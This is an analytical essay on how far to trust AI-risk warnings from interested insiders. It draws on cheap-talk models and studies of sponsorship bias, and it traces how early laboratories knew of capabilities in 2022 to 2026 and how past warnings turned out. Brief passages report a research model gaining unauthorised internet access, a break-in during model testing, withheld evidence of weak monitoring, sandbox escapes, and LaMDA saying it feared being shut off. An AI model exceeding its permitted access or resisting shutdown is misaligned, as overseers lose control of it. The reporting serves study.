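If ten interested experts gave warnings that were independent in this sense, the warnings would be strong evidence together, though each is weak alone. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the ten have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to raise the listener from 10% to about 86%. But if all ten warn because alarm is good for the shares they own, they would probably all have warned anyway. The other nine warnings would add nothing to the first, and the listener should stay at 14%.

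A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder would have been more likely to disagree had the first expert been mistaken. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener has heard the guru, a follower's agreement is certain whether the belief is true or false, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Even someone who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time adds no evidence if they are as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

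A second expert's agreement can add evidence if that expert ran a separate experiment, or heard the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws and found none. Two Anthropic employees with identical shares might therefore provide two pieces of evidence if they tested different models, although their shared interest would still weaken both. More than a thousand AI company employees signed the July 2026 appeal on pacing, but it provides far fewer than a thousand pieces of evidence, because many signers presumably relied on the same incidents and on one another. The same is true of investors who say the danger is exaggerated.

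The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties that listeners shouldn't start by assuming independence. His answer seems right for AI, where many of the leaders have worked together. A listener who can't tell how independent the ten experts are should end up between 14% and 86%.

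### What cheap talk can convey

The expert in the worked example has fixed habits and doesn't think about how listeners will react. Economists have also studied experts who choose their words strategically. They call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make and listeners can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model.

In a simple version of the model, the danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the expert knows the value. The listener wants to match the response to the danger, so a danger of 0.5 calls for a response of 0.5. The expert wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted. Both know these rules, including the size of the bias.

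Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the listener believed whatever number the expert gave, the expert would do better by adding 0.1 to the true one. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the expert would add 0.2, and soon the listener couldn't rely on the exact number.

But the expert can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. A listener who hears "below 0.3" responds with the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above 0.3" responds with 0.65. An expert who knows the danger is 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the expert tells the truth. An expert who knows it is 0.4 wants 0.5 and truthfully says "above". At exactly 0.3 the expert wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, and doesn't mind which message to send. No other boundary would work. If the boundary were 0.5, for instance, an expert who knew the danger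 was 0.45 would exaggerate by saying "above".

With a bias of *b*, the boundary falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, so at or above that level the expert always sounds the alarm and listeners learn nothing. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2017), shows that using *p* different messages requires a bias below 1/(2*p*(*p* − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

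With a bias of 0.1, even two messages cut the listener's average squared error by 63%, from about 0.083 to 0.031. The lower message is more informative, because "below 0.3" places the danger in the bottom 30% of the scale, while "above 0.3" covers the other 70%. So when someone who benefits from alarm says that a particular fear is overblown, that is more informative than another warning. A vague warning can also come from someone with precise knowledge, since the expert in the model knows the exact danger and still can't convey it.

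Dean also notes that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything and the expert has no reason to say anything meaningful. A person who has decided that every warning from an AI laboratory is marketing is much like that listener, because the laboratory's words alone could not change their mind, even if they were true.

The model assumes that the listener knows how biased the expert is, but people who argue about AI companies can't agree on whether alarm helps or hurts them. It also assumes that the expert lies without hesitation, which many people don't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, adds a penalty for lying, which can make communication more informative. Scientists who care about their reputations may therefore be able to convey more than the simple model allows.

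An expert can also gain credibility by giving up money. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studies what happens when an expert can visibly throw money away as well as speak, which expands what the expert and the listener can communicate. To separate sincere experts from insincere ones, the gesture has to cost them different amounts. In Michael Spence's model of education, more talented workers buy more schooling, so employers can treat schooling as a sign of talent. Giving up shares in an AI company could work similarly. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years loses little by giving up shares that pay out in fifteen, while someone who privately thinks the danger is invented loses a fortune. A donation small enough for any billionaire to make easily would not separate the two.

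### When silence is informative

Speakers could prove some claims about AI by publishing a test result or letting others repeat the test. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom showed that a sensible buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman holds back, so the salesman's best policy is to reveal everything that matters.

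Suppose five AI companies have models with different danger scores, from 1, the safest, to 5. Each company knows its own score, can prove it, and wants the public to stay calm. The company with a score of 1 publishes it. The public now knows that the four silent companies have an average score of 3.5, so the company with a score of 2 can improve its image by publishing too. That raises the average among the remaining three to 4, so the company with a score of 3 publishes. The company with a score of 4 then publishes to avoid being taken for a 4.5. Only the most dangerous company stays silent, so the public can infer its score.

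If a speaker gains from alarm, silence instead suggests that there is no frightening result, because the speaker would gladly publish one. A listener therefore needs to know what the speaker wants before interpreting their silence. This is difficult when a company may want investors to think its AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and customers to think it is safe.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact reported. Similarly, a laboratory that wants to alarm people might describe its five most frightening tests out of 500. Listeners should assume that the other 495 were no more frightening than the mildest of the five, and should ask how many tests the laboratory ran.

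The main result assumes that disclosure has no drawbacks and that the listener can tell when the speaker is holding something back. In AI, both conditions often fail. A laboratory that finds its model can help someone make a pathogen would be reckless to publish the full evidence, because the evidence would include the instructions. Publishing a test that shows how a model escaped its sandbox could help other people break sandboxes. Publication could also give a competitor a useful technique. Outsiders usually don't know which tests a laboratory has run, so they can't distinguish a company that is withholding an embarrassing result from one that never ran the test.

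In another invented example, 20 of 100 people who warn about AI have a specific frightening result and 80 don't. If publication were harmless, all 20 would publish, and listeners could be sure that the others had nothing. But suppose that publishing would be dangerous in 15 of the 20 cases, and those people keep their results secret. Then 95 people publish nothing, and 15 of them, about 16%, have a frightening result. The share was 20% before anyone decided whether to publish, so listeners learn almost nothing from a person's silence. An insincere speaker can also falsely claim to have a result too dangerous to share, so listeners can't treat that claim as proof.

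### Measured effects of interest

The best measurements of how much financial interest distorts what experts report come from medicine, because researchers run many trials of similar treatments and declare who paid for them. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

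A much larger comparison found a smaller effect. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

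Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% would draw favourable conclusions. They rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They found no sign that sponsored studies used worse methods by the usual standards, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means preventing patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment, so a reader who checked only for standard flaws would have missed the bias.

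Companies may also test products that are more likely to work, which would explain some of the difference without any distortion. But it wouldn't explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies were less likely to agree with the studies' own results (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Animal studies of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, suggest something similar. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that the independent studies found larger benefits. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

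Interest may therefore affect what researchers say about their data more than it affects the data. If AI laboratories are similar, outsiders should give more weight to a published test result than to an executive's essay about it. The overall effect in the Cochrane review is far smaller than the sixfold increase in false warnings in the worked example. But drug trials follow written protocols, and regulators inspect many of them. Nothing comparable restrains a chief executive's predictions about superintelligence, so interest could distort them much more.

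A natural remedy is to make speakers declare their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this protects listeners. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The researchers made 147 students either advisers or estimators and showed them six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

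In one group, advisers, like the estimators, earned more when the estimate was accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was high, and in one of these a bold notice told the estimators about this incentive. Advisers suggested $16.48 on average when their interests matched the estimators', $20.16 when the conflict was hidden and $24.16 when it was disclosed. Estimators who saw the notice trusted the advice somewhat less, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden. They also earned less per round, $1.25 instead of $1.59, although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

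Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had fair warning. The researchers also found a hint of self-deception. Advisers who profited from high estimates privately valued the jars at about a dollar more than the others did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

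The jar experiment had a weakness. People tended to underestimate the coins, so discounting an inflated suggestion could make their estimates less accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with four local houses and kept each estimator with the same adviser throughout. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when interests matched, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time the estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which helped their accuracy, but Cain reports that disclosure affected the payoffs in much the same way as before.

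Other researchers have found more favourable results for disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge this in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. The bias of a sincere adviser is harder to correct for. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI executives also have reputations to protect, but a listener can't find out which of them was right about extinction and then switch to a better adviser.

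Most people who hear Amodei or Altman already know that they run AI companies, but these experiments suggest that listeners may correct for this too much or too little. Numbers are particularly hard to ignore. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who hears Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10% may stay close to that figure even after deciding to disregard it. Writing down their own estimate before hearing his would at least show how far his had moved them.

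## What the laboratories knew before the public did

Since 2023, the public has learned of several hidden capabilities, meaning things an AI system could do that its developer knew about but had not made public. The time between the developer knowing and the public finding out shows how far ahead insiders were, and outsiders' statements from that period can be checked to see how well people guessed without access.

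### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Bill Gates saw it in September 2022. In a blog post a week after the release, he wrote that in the summer of 2022 he had challenged OpenAI to build an AI that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, which American teenagers take for university credit. He had expected this to take two or three years. Within a few months he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and six open-ended ones well enough for an outside examiner to give it the top grade.

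The public did not yet have a model as good as GPT-4. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the top tenth, though a later reanalysis put GPT-4 well below the top tenth.

Outsiders had to guess what GPT-4 would be like. One popular rumour gave it 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 500 times as many as GPT-3, and Altman said in January 2023 that people were "begging to be disappointed". Gary Marcus, who had not seen the model, correctly predicted in December 2022 that it would impress people but still make foolish mistakes and invent facts. Gates had access and so knew about an exam result that no outsider could have known, but Marcus foresaw the model's main faults from how earlier models behaved.

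Some members of the public had also used GPT-4 without knowing it. Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to a limited number of users in February 2023, and confirmed on the day GPT-4 was released that the chatbot had been running on it.

Gates's early look at the model didn't make him more afraid of AI. His post was mostly enthusiastic, and he wrote that a machine could turn against people but that this danger was no more urgent than before the recent advances. He had worried publicly about superintelligence since 2015, so he was not dismissing the subject.

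### Q*

On 16 November 2023 Altman told a business summit that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the past couple of weeks. OpenAI's board dismissed him the next day, and he returned within five days. On 22 November Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. It said that some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. Reuters described only one ability, solving mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren.

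The Verge then quoted another unnamed person, who said the board had never received such a letter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it had not resulted from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The claim that a secret discovery brought down the chief executive therefore has little support.

The project was real, however. Yann LeCun told people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*, but guessed that it was OpenAI's attempt to make language models plan, which most leading laboratories were working on. OpenAI had also given outsiders a clue in May 2023, when it published a paper on training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry.

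On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the full o1 model averaged 74% in a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous best model. The link between Q* and o1 rests mainly on press reports. If the link is real, insiders knew about an important new method roughly ten months before the public could use it.

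The researchers who were excited about schoolchildren's mathematics had noticed something most people would have missed, and reasoning models later became the basis of today's agents. But o1 was not a threat to humanity, and the method did not stay exclusive for long. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and explained its training method.

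### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to about fifty organisations that make or maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws first. Anthropic's own staff had been using a version since 24 February. Fortune had revealed the model's existence in late March, after finding a draft announcement that Anthropic had left unsecured.

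Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and the company couldn't describe those without helping criminals, so readers couldn't check most of its claim.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. The simulated company network had no defenders, so the institute couldn't say how the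 model would do against a well-protected target.

Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating how special the model was. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, reported that much smaller and cheaper models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when shown the relevant code. This is fair evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only model that could understand such flaws. But AISLE had picked out the code for the models, and finding the right few lines among millions is a large part of the work.

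The institute's result supports a position between Anthropic's and the sceptics'. Mythos Preview was clearly better than the public models of early April, but Opus 4.6 had already managed half of the simulated attack. At the end of the month the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, had also finished it, so the restricted model's lead on that test had lasted only a few weeks.

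Companies have since begun to restrict access to particular abilities as well as to whole models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at the start of September it would soon release its Astra model broadly. OpenAI also said that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first. Members of the public could therefore use Astra every day without seeing the abilities that had worried OpenAI.

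### The cryptography episode

Code-breaking has produced the best example of a secret that mattered. Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a 1977 system that still protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them quickly. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA this way, but standards bodies have been preparing "post-quantum" replacements based on other problems. Many of these problems involve lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

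On 28 July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using the model Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and experts had been examining it for two years. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and about $100,000 worth of computing. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For a scheme that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, that would leave 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

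The other attack sped up an existing method against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Anthropic stressed that neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Outsiders could test the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme, so they could verify this one capability of a restricted model themselves.

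*Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented a further result to a group of cryptographers at MIT on 16 November. Ten days later Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas who once worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories were withholding "one or more bombshells" in cryptography. By the weekend people were claiming online that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, the widely used version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this from a "few people", according to *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026).

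On 27 November, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) distinguished specific information from rumour more carefully than the people who repeated him. He had specific information that the laboratories would soon publish a major theoretical breakthrough, which would put no system in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous discoveries. He had no specific information about these, but he took them seriously because earlier rumours about the laboratories' mathematics had proved correct.

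The secret came out partly through public AI models. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the unpublished paper's title. This short code, computed from the title, didn't reveal it but would have let him prove later that he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that someone then used Gemini and Claude Fable to guess plausible titles until one produced the same code.

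Anthropic released its lattice papers on Monday 30 November. They describe a way for a quantum computer to solve certain structured lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, *n*³ steps is about a billion, *n* to the power log₂ *n* (which is quasi-polynomial) is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸. Designers of post-quantum systems had assumed that no quantum computer could solve these problems efficiently.

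Experts agreed that the result didn't endanger encryption in use but disagreed about whether it mattered. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called it "very significant", while Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption, according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026). Aaronson thought the field would have to fall back on less structured lattice problems, which need larger keys. The method is far too slow to use even on a working quantum computer, but he noted that researchers often improve such methods.

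Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "a total nothing result". He pointed out that the method would need a machine with more bits than there are atoms in the universe, and that RSA was still in use 32 years after Shor found a far more practical quantum attack on it. He accused Anthropic of letting a scare run for days when it could have published the papers. Aaronson also didn't understand why the company had waited once the rumours were circulating. The press largely took Recht's view. On 1 December, Tangermann (2026) called the announcement a "total nothing burger" in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*.

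That Monday, Anthropic also announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and to some people it looked as though something had frightened the company. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), but outsiders had no way to check this.

**The unpublished discoveries.** On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its notice said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The lattice papers did not fit that description. Officials said there was no immediate threat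 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

British cybersecurity officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main public-key systems, needed replacing. His advice didn't establish that anyone had broken either system.

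On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Companies that expected the old mathematics to last for decades would have had little reason to bring the date forward.

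The severity of the weaknesses is still unclear. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has named the affected systems or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. VandeHei (2026) gives the most detailed account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reporting that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer. In this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

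The reports that the NSA tried to stop the research are disputed. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to pause their work and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the request came before the RSA rumours began. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and adds that officials feared China could steal the work. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

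| Claim | Standing on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview weakened HAWK | Confirmed, and the designers withdrew the scheme |
| An AI model found a quantum attack on structured lattices | Published, but unusable in practice |
| Unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Confirmed by both companies and the NSA, with the details secret |
| The NSA asked companies to pause this research | Reported from unnamed sources; the NSA disputes the reports |
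| Companies could break encryption with enough computing power | Reported by VandeHei; the companies have not said so publicly |
| An AI company has broken RSA-2048 | Rumour, with no public evidence |

People on both sides drew conclusions too quickly. Those who spread the RSA rumour took a report of unspecified discoveries and claimed that RSA had been broken. Recht was right that the lattice papers were harmless, but he assumed they were the whole secret, and the NSA's notice appeared a day later. Aaronson did better because he said which of his claims rested on specific information and which on rumour.

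According to VandeHei, the two companies kept the most alarming discovery quiet for months, then said it was no immediate threat. This is also evidence against the theory that AI companies publicise every danger they can find. They may have had commercial reasons for holding back too, since neither company would want to be blamed for a panic about online banking.

### What goes wrong during development

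Insiders also learn how models behave before the models are ready for customers. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing models. The public heard about it within weeks, perhaps partly because the victim was another company with its own records. In late August, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

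In September a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet when it was not supposed to have any. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, even though pausing sets a company back against its competitors. It publicly described the episode and its new safeguards in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. No outside company had to repair any damage, so the public depended much more on OpenAI for the facts.

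Customers rarely see behaviour like this, because developers train models further and add safeguards before selling them. Staff therefore have a better idea of how often models misbehave and by how small a margin the precautions work. The evidence developers withhold can be worse than what they publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of a risk report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

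These incidents support the warnings better than a high exam score does, because they involve models doing things nobody intended. But they don't show how much damage a future model would do outside a test environment.

### How far ahead the laboratories are

The gap between the dates is a rough measure of how long each secret lasted. Most of the gaps are minimums, because the laboratory may have known about the result before the first date.

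| What insiders had | Inside the company by | Public by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |
| Reasoning models (Q*, then o1) | November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (announcement only) | 6 weeks |
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | 23 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 13 days |
| Lattice attack | 16 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 weeks |
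| Weaknesses in current cryptography | Summer 2026 | 2 December 2026 (existence only) | 3 to 6 months |

OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day in October, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The paper on the conjecture is dated 13 days earlier. In mathematics, at least, OpenAI was publishing faster than outsiders could read. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs yet.

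Several laboratories can evidently know of a discovery, or be close to making it, before the public hears of it. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, although Anthropic's proof gave a somewhat stronger bound. OpenAI probably had its proof, or most of it, before Anthropic's appeared. The two companies also separately found weaknesses in cryptography.

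Outsiders with public models are not far behind either. On the day of the two Valiant proofs, three researchers posted the first method that solves a classic network problem in time proportional to the network's size without relying on chance. The problem is to find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. The researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with minimal human help. According to Aaronson, the problem had been open for decades, and his wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on it. The public model could do work that would have astonished specialists a year earlier, so outsiders can use it to learn a lot about roughly what the laboratories have.

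Test scores suggest a similarly short lead for models that only selected users can try. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that Google's Carbon had taken first place on its index of general ability while still restricted. Carbon scored nine points more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. On 9 November, 12 days after Carbon took the lead, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first. But the firm can test only the models that companies let it use, so the 12-day figure applies to restricted models and probably understates the lead of unreleased ones.

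A laboratory might have a discovery that nobody has leaked, so the secrets that came out are an unreliable guide to the size of those that haven't. But the secrets in these cases were poorly kept, which is evidence against a very large hidden lead. Reuters learned of Q*, Fortune found Mythos Preview, and talk of a cryptographic bombshell was public ten days after Anthropic briefed the experts at MIT. A capability years ahead of what the public has would have to stay secret even though thousands of people work at these companies, many of them move between competitors, and every competitor has a commercial reason to release something better.

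The lead could still grow. If AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, as Amodei says, a two-month head start is worth more than it was in 2022. The companies have been debating whether to never release their strongest models, according to employees Mills interviewed. Government secrecy could also widen the lead. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

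The cases so far suggest that laboratories learn of particular AI abilities, such as passing exams, reasoning through mathematics and breaking into software, between a few weeks and about ten months before the public does. That lead makes insiders worth listening to about what AI will be able to do next year, and it was enough for someone at Anthropic to have known in the autumn of 2026 that some of the internet's cryptography was weaker than the public believed. The cases don't suggest that anyone has a hidden system years ahead of the public ones, or private evidence that settles whether AI will cause human extinction.

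## How past warnings from insiders turned out

Early access helps only if insiders correctly judge what they see. Outsiders can now check some of insiders' past claims, because those claims came with a date or concerned a model that the public later got to use. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do should be scored separately from forecasts of harm.

### Musk's ten years

In November 2014 Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most", which meant by November 2019, or November 2024 at the latest.

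Musk's forecast did not come true by either deadline. At the first, the most notorious language model was GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs. By the second, criminals were using AI for fraud and fake images, but Musk had said he did not mean narrow AI. He was worried about "digital superintelligences" escaping into the internet. The nearest match so far is the Hugging Face break-in, which came 20 months after the later deadline and did little damage.

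Taken literally, Musk gave a timeframe for a risk rather than an event. That allows a defence of his warning, since a risk can exist for ten years without anything happening, but it also means no outcome could have counted against him. Commenters on *Musk on AGI Timeframes* disagreed at the time about how to test the warning. One would have accepted either the loss of 10% of jobs to bots, followed by unrest, or programs that beat people at captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Another thought ordinary policy could handle problems like those. In 2024 researchers in Zurich built a program that solved all of Google's image captchas, so Musk's warning arguably passed the captcha test, which shows that the test was weak.

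### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November, and studied risks and benefits between releases. Meanwhile, other researchers reproduced all or part of the model. One of them, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company.

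When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that November, it also reported its partners' findings. People surveyed by Cornell University gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same to write propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it couldn't know about every threat.

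OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, but the harm it feared did not visibly follow. Its delay in releasing the full model can't be the whole explanation, because no known wave of abuse followed the public release in November 2019 either. Abuse came later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. OpenAI's August 2019 prediction that the problems of large models would grow over time has held up much better than its fear about GPT-2.

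Some people at OpenAI saw the episode partly as practice. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and might have to create them. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had also released a model in stages, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which held back Mythos Preview in 2026 on much stronger evidence of danger.

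### LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told The Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's unreleased conversational model, was sentient, meaning it had feelings. He had been testing it since the previous autumn for hateful language. He published a long transcript in which LaMDA's replies described it as a person that was afraid of being turned off. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his evidence and that the evidence did not support his claim. The company dismissed him in July.

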